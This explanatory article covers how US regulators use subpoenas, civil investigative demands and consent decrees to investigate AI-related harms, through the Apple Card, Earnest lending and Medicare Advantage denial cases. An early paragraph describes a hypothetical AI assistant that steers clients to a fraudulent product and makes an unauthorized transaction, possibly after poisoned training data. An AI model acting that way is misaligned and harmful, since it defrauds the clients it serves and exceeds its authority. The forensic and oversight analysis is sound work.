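# Investigating AI harms through compelled disclosure, without access to the model

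## What investigators can demand, and what a demand cannot show

In the United States, state and federal officials investigate harms in which a company's AI system may have played a part, such as a refused loan, a shopper wrongly matched to a list of thieves, a car that did not brake, or a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. The officials seldom have the system itself. It runs on the company's computers or a supplier's, the company may have changed it since the harm occurred, and few laws entitle investigators to test it. Officials rely instead on compelled disclosure, in which the law requires a company to give them documents, data, written answers or testimony.

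Often two companies hold that information. The developer, or vendor, builds or sells the AI system, and the deployer uses it on customers, patients, shoppers or applicants. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how much the difference matters. A financial advisory firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which over several weeks steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The firm can review its logs and its instructions to the assistant, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can inspect it and test whether someone planted bad examples in the training data. A regulator who arrives afterwards sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause with much less confidence. The regulator can use compulsion to get what the two companies have.

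### The instruments

A subpoena is an order to produce documents or to appear and testify. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and congressional committees all issue them; Alabama's 2026 subpoena to OpenAI is one example. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, a commissioner signs the subpoena under a resolution that authorizes compulsory process in the matter (FTC, 2025). The investigation must be authorized, but the agency doesn't need proof that anyone broke the law. If a company ignores the subpoena, the FTC has to ask a federal district court for an order, and the company risks penalties for contempt only if it defies the court.

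A civil investigative demand (CID) is an agency's or attorney general's order to produce documents, answers or testimony before any lawsuit. The FTC's consumer protection staff must use CIDs, not subpoenas, to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so a federal inquiry into a misleading AI product will usually rely on them. Unlike a subpoena, a CID can also require the recipient to write new answers, separately and under oath. Under the U.S. Code, the Commission needs reason to believe that the recipient may hold relevant information. It need not believe that the recipient did anything wrong, but each CID must state the suspected conduct under investigation and the law that applies. The recipient normally has 20 days or less to ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and the Commission must again go to a district court to enforce it. State attorneys general have their own CID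 powers and typically send CIDs to both targets and witnesses, according to Gibson Dunn's *Seeking Discovery from State Agencies in State Attorney General Litigation* (2025).

Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order a company to file a special report answering questions about its business and practices. The FTC doesn't need to suspect a violation, because it can use 6(b) orders for studies with no enforcement purpose. A company that fails to file receives a notice of default and, after thirty days, owes a penalty for each additional day.

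Regulators that oversee a single industry often begin an investigation with a letter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, sends manufacturers information requests when it looks into a possible defect. It usually sends them after complaints or crashes, long before it has found anything wrong. Federal law sets civil penalties for manufacturers that do not answer.

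Congressional document requests usually start as letters too, but a company may lawfully decline a letter from a member of Congress. A committee can follow up with a subpoena, which requires a legislative purpose but not a suspected violation. Enforcement is slow because the full House or Senate has to vote to hold the company in contempt, and then either the Justice Department prosecutes or the chamber sues.

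A consent decree is a court-enforceable settlement reached at the end of an investigation. Officials allege a violation, the company agrees to terms, often without admitting the allegation, and a judge enters the decree. A company that breaks it risks contempt. The FTC also settles cases by consent order, which the Commission issues itself after thirty days of public comment. A company that violates a final order is liable for a civil penalty for each violation. Because the company agrees to the terms, a decree can require work that officials would struggle to get by subpoena, such as regularly measuring its system's results.

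### How far a demand reaches

Courts give investigators wide latitude to demand information. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a federal agency's demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC had won a decree against salt producers over their pricing and accepted their reports of compliance, but four years later it ordered far more detailed reports. Two producers refused, calling the order a "fishing expedition". The Court assumed for the sake of argument that it was one, and ruled for the FTC anyway. Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion that the law is being broken, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not". The Court had already held, in *Oklahoma Press Publishing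 Co. v. Walling* (1946), that an agency seeking corporate records does not need the probable cause that a search warrant requires.

State courts can give investigators even more latitude. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) collected several rulings in 2024. In New York, the meat company Tyson Foods failed to quash a subpoena about price gouging because it could not show that the documents were "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry". Recipients do better when they challenge the investigator's authority. A Michigan appeals court stopped the attorney general from investigating Eli Lilly's insulin prices under the state's consumer protection act because the act exempts conduct that another regulator has specifically authorized. The state's supreme court then agreed to hear the case. A company selling AI into a licensed industry could try the same argument in a state with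 a similar exemption.

Burden is a weaker objection than it sounds, at least when a company raises it late. In *Morton Salt*, the salt producers had never asked the FTC to narrow its order, and the Court expected them to have tried that first, with evidence of what compliance would cost. The justices favored accommodation over refusal in that case and later ones. The order that the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Civil Aeronautics Board v. Hermann* (1957) gave the agency its documents with "minimum interference" to the business. So the two sides bargain over dates, search terms and samples, and for an AI system the bargain can determine what the inquiry is able to find. An investigator who accepts 500 sample decisions instead of all 200,000 may learn what the system does to some people but not how often it does so to a particular group.

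The next limit is that a company need only produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Under the federal CID statute, it swears that it has produced every such document that is responsive, and that its written answers contain everything in its "possession, custody, control, or knowledge". A hospital or shop that never received its vendor's accuracy tests can therefore truthfully swear that it has handed over everything. It is less settled whether a company "controls" documents it could get by asking for them. The cases that Gibson Dunn describes concern state agencies' files, but their reasoning also applies to vendors' files. In August 2025 a federal court in Washington State ordered the state to produce its agencies' records because it had a legal right to obtain them. The same month the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to treat California's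 attorney general as controlling the files of every state agency. A deployer whose contract entitles it to audit reports from its vendor looks more like the first case than the second. A separate demand to the vendor is surer, but the investigator must know who the vendor is and what to ask for.

A recipient may also claim privilege. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related protection covers material that lawyers prepare for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, but a company whose lawyers commissioned a study of bias in its system may resist handing over the study. Corporations cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. In one of the rulings NAAG collected, a New Jersey court applied that rule to a grocery business that wanted to withhold records from before it incorporated.

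Trade-secret claims mostly affect what happens to information after a company hands it over. The U.S. Code forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains, but allows it to share them with federal and state law enforcement. FTC investigations are also generally non-public until the agency files a complaint. Investigators can therefore know far more about a system than the public does, and outsiders who judge an inquiry by its press release may be seeing only a small part of it.

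Until 2026, a company or charity that objected to a state subpoena generally had to fight it first in state court. The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) changed that for some recipients. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a religious pregnancy counseling charity for 28 categories of documents, including the names, phone numbers and employers of most of its donors. Neither the attorney general's office nor the state's consumer affairs division had received a complaint about the charity from the public. Lower courts dismissed the charity's federal suit because no state court had yet ordered it to produce anything. On April 29, the justices unanimously reversed. They reasoned that donors would hesitate to support the charity as soon as they learned of the demand, so the injury to its freedom of association began when the attorney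 general made the demand and lasted as long as the demand stood.

The ruling allowed the charity, First Choice Women's Resource Centers, to sue but did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. The charity went back to the district court and in June renewed its request for an injunction (First Choice Women's Resource Centers, 2026). A West Virginia case went further on the merits. In October, a federal judge temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing subpoenas for ten years of two environmental groups' files (Reason, 2026, *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits*). The judge stressed that the groups sold nothing relevant to the subpoenas and that the attorney general had not identified any consumer who had been cheated. In November, the attorney general agreed to withdraw the subpoenas (Johnson, 2026, *McCuskey withdraws subpoena in Rivers,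 350 lawsuit*).

An AI company will find it harder than these plaintiffs did to challenge a demand in federal court. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) advises businesses that the ruling gives them leverage where a demand touches speech, association or editorial judgment, but says it does not open every subpoena to federal challenge. A request for a lender's error rates involves none of these, though a request for a chatbot company's rules on political content or its dealings with advocacy groups comes closer. The ruling also leaves the usual process for challenging federal agencies' demands largely unchanged. A company that fears only what a court might later order must still object to the agency or wait until the agency goes to court.

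### What records can answer

All these instruments are mostly limited to records and answers that already exist, though no court imposed that limit. If the FTC asks "What is the system's error rate for Spanish speakers?", the company must give what it has or knows, and if it never measured the rate, "we do not know" is a complete answer. A 6(b) order comes nearest to requiring something new, because the company has to write a report, but it compiles that report from facts it already holds. The salt producers warned in 1950 that the FTC might next order carmakers to file automobiles as part of their reports, and the Court replied that the power stopped "considerably short" of that. Congress has since let the FTC demand "tangible things" by CID, but the statute mentions submitting things and answering questions, not running an experiment. Once a lawsuit begins, federal discovery rules allow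 one side to ask to test or sample the other's data, and a few statutes grant regulators testing powers, but most of the inquiries that matter here happen earlier and without such a statute.

How much this hinders an investigator depends on the question. Suppose a résumé-screening tool rejects a woman with a two-year gap in her employment, and she complains to her state's attorney general. Her complaint raises four questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

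1. What did the company know? Internal documents answer this: test reports, earlier complaints, emails between engineers and managers, with testimony to fill in the gaps. They might include a memo warning that the tool marked down career breaks.
2. What did the system do? System logs, the automatic records of what a system did and when, can establish that the tool scored her at 31 out of 100 and rejected her before any person had read the résumé.
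3. How often did it do this? Only complete records will do, covering every applicant the tool accepted as well as those it turned away. Complaints supply a count of unhappy people and no total to divide it by.
4. What would it have done with a different input? This takes a test: the same résumé with the gap filled in and everything else unchanged, which is a counterfactual test.

Compelled disclosure suits the question of knowledge best, because companies write things down. It can answer the questions about conduct and frequency only if the company kept the data, since a subpoena cannot recover what was never saved. With AI, investigators cannot safely assume the data was kept. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that some of the most revealing evidence, such as the full text in front of a language model when it responded, exists only briefly and that companies rarely save it.

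The hard question is what the tool would have done with a different input. Investigators can approximate an answer from decision records, the stored inputs and outcomes of past decisions, by comparing the woman's result with those of similar applicants who had no gap. Those applicants will differ from her in other ways too, and the company will say that those differences explain the outcome. Testing the tool removes that defence, but it requires one of two kinds of model access. With query access, the attorney general's staff can choose inputs and see the outputs, so they can submit her résumé with and without the gap. With internal access, they can inspect the code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data or configuration, and might find a setting that subtracts points for every month out of work. An investigator with only a subpoena can end up with thousands of pages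 of logs and internal email about a system they cannot test.

Model access also has weaknesses. The vendor may have updated the tool since it rejected the woman, so the staff could be testing a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list reliable proof of which version was running as an unsolved problem. Many AI systems also give different outputs for the same input, so one pair of résumés proves little and the staff would have to run the comparison many times. Testing the model also cannot show whether a manager had read the memo.

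## Lending: testing a model through its past decisions

Comparing a rejected applicant with similar applicants is a well-developed method in lending, though it is a rough substitute for testing a résumé tool. A lender's software turns each application into an approval or a refusal, a credit limit and an interest rate, and the lender stores those results with the facts they were based on. When customers accused Goldman Sachs of giving women less credit than men, New York's financial regulator examined the outcomes of nearly 400,000 applicants and reported no test of the model itself.

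### The Apple Card complaint

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. Apple's name was on the advertising, but Goldman Sachs did the underwriting, deciding whom to lend to, how much and at what price. On November 7 a technology entrepreneur, whom Banking Dive identified as David Heinemeier Hansson, began to complain on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and the entrepreneur blamed the bank's algorithm. A co-founder of Apple then described a similar gap between his terms and his wife's.

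Within days the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'. It denied considering gender. According to 9to5Mac, Carey Halio, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs Bank, told customers in a statement that the bank did not know their gender or marital status when they applied.

That denial covered only one of the two kinds of discrimination that regulators then recognized under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against bias in lending. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes without adequate justification. A model can cause it without any information about sex. Fortune (2019) suggested two ways this might happen with the Apple Card. A model that relies on individual income could penalize the lower earner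 in a wealthy household, and one that relies on credit history could penalize someone whose accounts are in a spouse's name.

Goldman Sachs's bank has a New York charter, so the state already supervised it. In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services said it had gathered several thousand pages of records and written answers from Apple and Goldman Sachs, and had interviewed witnesses and applicants who complained. It also had the bank's underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints.

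The department asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had submitted a discrimination complaint. In every case the bank named the factors, such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments, and the department found the decisions consistent with the bank's policy. The comparison across all the applicants is stronger evidence, because these explanations came from the company under investigation and the department mentions no counterfactual test.

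### Comparing like with like

Investigators often begin with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest approval rate. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 600 from the first and 450 from the second. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the ratio is 0.75. Employment regulators in the United States have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so investigators would look further into a ratio of 0.75.

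The lender might answer that the two groups have different credit histories. To check, the investigator sorts the applicants into high and low credit bands and compares the two groups' approval rates within each band.

| Credit band | First group: applicants | First group: approved | Second group: applicants | Second group: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 560 (70%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
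| Low | 200 | 40 (20%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 450 (45%) |

The lender approved 70% of high-band applicants and 20% of low-band applicants in both groups, so the ratio of the groups' approval rates within each band is exactly 1. The overall gap exists only because a larger share of the first group is in the high band.

Regression analysis extends this controlled comparison to many characteristics at once. The analyst estimates how much each one, such as income or missed payments, affects the outcome, and whether sex still makes a difference between applicants who are otherwise alike. The New York department ran a regression on the Apple Card data and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact.

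To run that regression, the department needed to know which applicants were women, and the bank said it did not have that information. The department did not explain how it dealt with this. In *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, explained that lenders other than mortgage lenders generally may not collect demographic information. It said analysts usually calculate the probability that an applicant is a woman from the Social Security Administration's published counts of first names by gender and year of birth. For race and national origin, they use surnames and neighborhoods. The CFPB assessed its own method, in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, on mortgage applicants whose race and ethnicity were on record.

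Wrong guesses about which group people belong to usually make a gap look smaller. If an analyst mistakenly put 10% of each group in the example into the other group, the approval rates would be 58.5% and 46.5%. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 12, and the ratio would rise from 0.75 to about 0.79.

The larger uncertainty is which characteristics the department held equal. It did not publish them or the overall approval rates for women and men, so outsiders cannot tell whether the controls removed a gap. In the worked example, the gap disappears only if the investigator accepts the credit band as a fair basis for lending. If the band depends on whether applicants have paid their own debts on time, the lender can defend it as a measure of risk. But if it depends on whose name is on the mortgage, and couples in the second group usually put the house in the other spouse's name,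 the band itself produces the disparity, and controlling for it hides that disparity.

The investigator has to ask whether the band predicts repayment and whether some other criterion would predict it as well with a smaller gap between the groups. Further comparison of approvals within the bands cannot answer either question. Suppose that counting rent payments as well would have moved 200 of the second group's low-band applicants, and none of the first group's, into the high band without raising defaults. The lender would then have approved 140 of those 200 instead of 40, raising the second group's approvals to 550 and the ratio to 0.92.

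The department acknowledged this weakness, noting that lenders may lawfully consider income, assets and credit history, although all three often reflect past discrimination. Payday lenders, for instance, seldom report repaid loans, but unpaid ones frequently appear on credit reports, so such a loan can damage a borrower's credit score but rarely improve it. The department also found that spouses who complained of unequal treatment typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one.

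The department criticized the companies for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Goldman Sachs had made new cardholders wait six months to appeal their terms, then dropped the rule as soon as the complaints became news, which convinced the department that the bank could have reviewed cases faster. The department also blamed internal deadlines for a rushed launch. Goldman Sachs had broken no rule by leaving customers without an explanation, because lenders legally had to give reasons when they refused credit but not when they set a low limit. During the inquiry, the companies began explaining credit terms on the card's website and started a program to help rejected applicants qualify.

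### Earnest and the choice of variables

Massachusetts directly challenged the lending criteria of Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. Earnest's models scored applicants to help decide whether to lend to them and at what rate. On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that Earnest had agreed to settle an investigation into its underwriting (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement was an assurance of discontinuance, an agreement that the attorney general files in court in place of a lawsuit.

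In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state objected to a variable called the Cohort Default Rate, a U.S. Department of Education figure for the average loan default rate at a particular college. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model converted it into a subscore that counted towards the applicant's total. An applicant with a spotless record could therefore get a lower score because other people from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this was more likely to happen to Black and Hispanic applicants than to white ones, and that it led to disparities in approvals and loan terms. An investigator who compared only applicants with equal scores could have missed the effect, because the college's default rate was already part of the score.

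A lender can argue that a college's default rate helps predict whether its graduates will repay. According to the attorney general, Earnest would have struggled to make that argument, because its staff had used their own discretion to pick variables and weights, with no firm procedure for checking that they predicted default. The company then designed another model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate those earlier decisions.

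The state's other main target was Earnest's automatic rejection rules, known as knockout rules. Until June 2023, Earnest refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. The software applied this rule at the first screening, before applicants had submitted a full application or been assessed for ability to repay. The attorney general alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Investigators can find a rule like this by reading the company's policy, without running a regression.

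Earnest's records also contained evidence about its human decision-makers. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the model in practice, although written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions. An underwriter could offer someone with a job at a top law firm better terms than the score supported. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried about colleagues misapplying adjustments. Earnest also sometimes gave rejected applicants the wrong reason. Staff picked reasons from a drop-down menu, and versions of that menu lacked some of the educational variables the models used, so employees chose another reason when the true one was missing. Later, a model generated the reasons. When it failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without being able to see how that model reached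 its decision.

The testing allegations matter most for investigators without model access. The state said Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, examined the effect of certain variables, or checked its underwriters' individual decisions for bias. Company policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met fair lending standards, but the officer never received a written certification. A subpoena cannot obtain test results that don't exist, but Massachusetts treated the failure to test as an unfair practice in itself.

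Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. It said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. No court ruled on the claims. The state published no approval rates by race, so outsiders cannot judge how large the alleged disparity was.

The company agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a ranking of applicants' schools, end the green-card rule, and set up an internal team to oversee its algorithms. It must test its underwriting models and knockout rules for fair lending problems every year and after certain events, such as a model update.

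Some other duties will make any future inquiry easier. Earnest must keep an inventory of its underwriting models, with each model's training data, parameters and dates of use. With it, Massachusetts could establish which version Earnest used for a given decision. For each application, the company must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction and the outcome, and it must keep its documentation of automated decisions for four years. It must also send the attorney general annual reports for three years after an initial review, and hand over raw data about Massachusetts customers on request.

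### Examiners who built other models

Federal examiners went further than either state. The CFPB supervises lenders as well as investigating them, so its examiners can check a company's compliance without first suspecting a violation. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published that January, describes recent examinations of unnamed credit card and auto lenders.

At the card lenders, examiners found worse outcomes in approvals and pricing for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Their analysis suggested that the way the lenders had developed or used their scoring models caused part of the difference. The examiners then looked for better models using open-source debiasing tools, which typically retrain a model many times while penalizing gaps between groups. They kept each lender's credit strategy and type of machine learning algorithm the same. For most of the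 models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predict about as well as the original.

This comes close to answering the question that the worked example left open. If another model predicts default equally well with a smaller gap, the lender will struggle to argue that its business requires the original. However, the CFPB gave no figures for the disparities or accuracy, and it called the replacements "potential" alternatives, which the lenders still had to evaluate. Its examiners told the lenders to search for such models themselves and to document the business need for each existing model, which the lenders had begun to do.

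Some of the auto lenders' models had more than 1,000 input variables, which makes it hard to notice when one variable, or a combination of them, is a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. The lenders had no adequate process for reviewing variables before using them. They kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, even if it might have predicted a protected characteristic. They also had not checked that they gave rejected applicants the real reasons for the decision, the same problem Massachusetts later alleged at Earnest.

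The CFPB has since abandoned this line of work. Its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* announced that the agency would no longer use disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, in line with an executive order. It had closed the parts of open examinations and investigations that relied on the theory and terminated orders based on it. The agency now concentrates on cases with direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination and identified victims. Its *Semi-Annual Report, October 2024 - December 2025* added that it had closed nearly 1,500 supervisory actions, 76% of the total, and most of its open examinations.

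It then changed Regulation B, which implements ECOA, to expressly exclude disparate impact from July 21, 2026. In August, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the FTC had dropped the theory as well. Searching for less discriminatory models is part of disparate impact analysis, so the federal agencies that could most easily do it no longer have a reason to. A regression may still show unequal treatment of similar applicants, but direct evidence of intent has to come from documents and testimony.

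Fair housing groups and two firms sued over the new rule in May, so the change may not last. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, expects the question of whether ECOA permits disparate impact claims to reach the Supreme Court. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule remains in force while the parties file briefs until January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in October. Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature passed a bill to let the state increase its own enforcement. States can also use their own consumer protection laws, as Massachusetts did alongside ECOA in the Earnest case.

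### What a lender's records leave out

Past decisions are good evidence in lending mainly because the law makes lenders keep records of them. Regulation B requires a lender to keep consumer applications, and the information it used to judge them, for 25 months. The lender must also give specific reasons when it refuses credit. An investigator can compare thousands of loan decisions because each is a yes or no, a limit or a rate. Comparing chatbot conversations would be much harder.

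Those files hold the results of the models the lender used and, occasionally, of an experiment. After the Apple Card's launch, Goldman Sachs reconsidered some applicants it would otherwise have refused for lack of credit history, based on their purchases from Apple. It dropped the program after concluding that the data did not make its credit decisions more accurate, and the New York department could review that conclusion. If a lender never tries an alternative, there is nothing to review until someone builds one, as the CFPB's examiners did.

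Even then, a lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans but not whether the people it refused would have. Earnest's new records will include defaults and late payments, but only on loans it made. An investigator who suspects that the company rejected creditworthy people will have to estimate from similar borrowers whether they would have repaid, or look for evidence that they repaid other lenders.

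Records of past decisions leave out people who never applied, which can improve a lender's figures. Suppose the lender's marketing in the worked example had put off 300 of the second group's 500 low-band applicants. The lender would have approved 390 of the remaining 700, about 56%, and the adverse impact ratio would have risen from 0.75 to 0.93. The lender would have looked fairer, although 60 of the 300 would have got a loan if they had applied.

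Regulation B has long prohibited lenders from discouraging applications on grounds such as race. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group representing the plaintiffs in the October suit, the ban had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping branches and marketing out of Black communities. The 2026 rule narrowed the ban. Massachusetts investigated Earnest's targeted advertising as well as its underwriting, but none of the resulting allegations concerned who had seen the advertisements. To find out who never had the chance to apply, investigators need data on who saw a lender's marketing, similar to the measurements that a federal settlement required Meta to make of its ad delivery.

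## Health insurers: what denial rates reveal about care algorithms

Health insurers also approve or refuse requests one at a time and store the results. But when a U.S. Senate subcommittee investigated whether insurers were using algorithms to refuse care to older Americans, it collected yearly totals, so its staff could not compare similar patients the way New York's financial regulator had compared similar Apple Card applicants.

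The inquiry concerned Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over, and under Medicare Advantage the government pays private companies a set amount per member to provide the coverage. These insurers must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers, but they may require prior authorization, meaning a doctor or hospital needs the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Traditional Medicare seldom requires it.

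Insurers have a particular incentive to refuse post-acute care, the treatment that follows a hospital stay. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat critically ill patients for extended periods. In 2022, traditional Medicare spent about $14,650 on the average skilled nursing facility stay and about $1,907 on 30 days of home health visits.

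### The Senate inquiry

In May 2023 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Senator Richard Blumenthal, sought records from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The three companies covered 58% of Medicare Advantage members. The subcommittee asked for the number of requests and denials for each year from 2019 to 2022, split by type of facility, which insurers did not have to report to regulators. It also asked how the companies trained and assessed their reviewers, and how they chose and monitored predictive software.

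*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, records no outright refusal by the companies to produce anything. They briefed the staff and produced more than 280,000 pages, but the staff still could not establish how far Humana used predictive tools to deny requests, or how many of UnitedHealthcare's home health patients had first asked for a nursing facility and been turned down.

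The table shows the share of prior authorization requests that each insurer initially denied. The subcommittee published the rates and request counts for each type of facility, and the totals for Humana and CVS are averages of those rates, weighted by request count.

| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
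| Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, all post-acute | 20.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
| Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, all post-acute | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
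| Skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care rose slightly, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. Regulators saw only that figure, so they could not tell that post-acute denials had more than doubled. CVS's steady rate also hid a rise in denials, from roughly 36,000 a year to 61,000, because the number of post-acute requests the company reviewed grew by 57.5%. Its membership grew by about 40% over the same period.

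### When the mix of requests changes

A denial rate can also rise when the insurer has changed nothing. Suppose that 60% of requests are simple, and the insurer denies 5% of them, while the other 40% are complex, and it denies 20%. The overall rate is 11%:

0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 20% = 3% + 8% = 11%

The next year hospitals send sicker patients, and the mix becomes 30% simple and 70% complex. The same software and the same reviewers now produce a rate of 15.5%:

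0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 20% = 1.5% + 14% = 15.5%

Humana's overall denial rate for post-acute care rose by about four percentage points between 2019 and 2022, even though its rate fell for skilled nursing and inpatient rehabilitation and rose only for long-term acute care. The overall rate rose because skilled nursing, which Humana rarely refused, shrank from 72% of its post-acute requests to 61%. With the 2019 mix of requests, the 2022 rate would have been 19.5%, lower than in 2019. One likely reason for the smaller share is that Humana suspended prior authorization for skilled nursing in parts of the country during the pandemic, which removed many easy approvals from the count.

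UnitedHealthcare's mix of facilities barely changed, so it does not explain the rise in the insurer's denial rate. With the 2019 mix, the 2022 rate would still have been about 22.6%. The mix of patients within each type of facility could have changed, though. During the pandemic, for example, Medicare waived its rule that patients spend three days in a hospital before entering a skilled nursing facility. The subcommittee's staff argued that members' need for care had not fallen, partly because a federal advisory commission had found nursing facility patients in Medicare Advantage similar to those in traditional Medicare. But that finding compares patients in the two programs, not the requests that UnitedHealthcare received in different years. Even so, a change in patients would have to be extreme to multiply the skilled nursing denial rate by nine in three years. UnitedHealthcare probably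 became stricter, but the rates cannot establish whether software, company policy or individual reviewers caused this.

### What the internal documents establish

All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automated tools could approve requests but not deny them, and that a physician had to make any final denial on medical grounds. The staff accepted that this might be technically true, but they suspected that reviewers felt pressure to follow the software and looked for evidence in the companies' files.

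In early 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. According to the minutes, testing had shortened reviews and increased denials, because the reviewers were "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". The committee tentatively approved the model in May. Managers therefore knew that a tool had raised denials in testing, but this does not establish that the extra denials were wrong, and the model was not specific to post-acute care. If the company's explanation was right, the extra denials should have been upheld on appeal at least as often as the others, but the subcommittee had no appeal results for the test.

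CVS's documents are clearest about how much it expected to save. In October 2022 the company estimated that automating as many as 174,000 initial reviews of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs. It estimated the medical savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion. Both figures cover all its insurance business. CVS had also tested a model that approved admissions automatically. The model approved some requests that CVS would have denied, and did so ten times as often for post-acute care as for acute hospital care. CVS said it did not use that model for admissions during the years under review. It did use Post-Acute Analytics, an AI monitoring service meant to reduce spending on skilled nursing. The company first expected the service to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, and within months raised the estimate to $77.3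 million. It ended the program in 2023.

CVS acknowledged that human reviewers could see the notes its software left on a case, but said it did not direct them to read or rely on them. To check that, investigators would need to know how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

Humana's files suggested that human reviewers were behind its rising denials. In late 2021, Humana trained more than 100 reviewers on long-term acute care hospitals, which it called a "high cost intervention". The training included two sample cases, and the correct answer in both was to deny admission. The staff noted that Humana's denial rate for these hospitals then rose, and was 54% higher in 2022 than in 2020. But the pandemic had made the 2020 rate unusually low, and the 2022 rate was only 7% above that of 2019. The documents contained no evidence that predictive software caused the increase.

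### nH Predict

nH Predict, the tool that drew the most suspicion, estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. Its developer, naviHealth, manages post-acute care for several insurers. naviHealth has had a contract with Humana since 2017, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought it in May 2020.

The closest link the subcommittee found between a prediction and a denial was in one patient's records. The patient entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019, and nH Predict projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied coverage on the 17th day. This timing would result if the software set the date, but also if the projection was accurate and a physician independently concluded that the patient was ready to leave.

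A January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation included notes saying that a naviHealth coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. The staff could not find out who wrote the notes. UnitedHealthcare replied that nH Predict did not make admission decisions, and that the document was wrong if it suggested otherwise. Another document told naviHealth staff not to "guide providers or give providers answers" when collecting information for a request. It shows how the company controlled calls with providers but does not mention a prediction.

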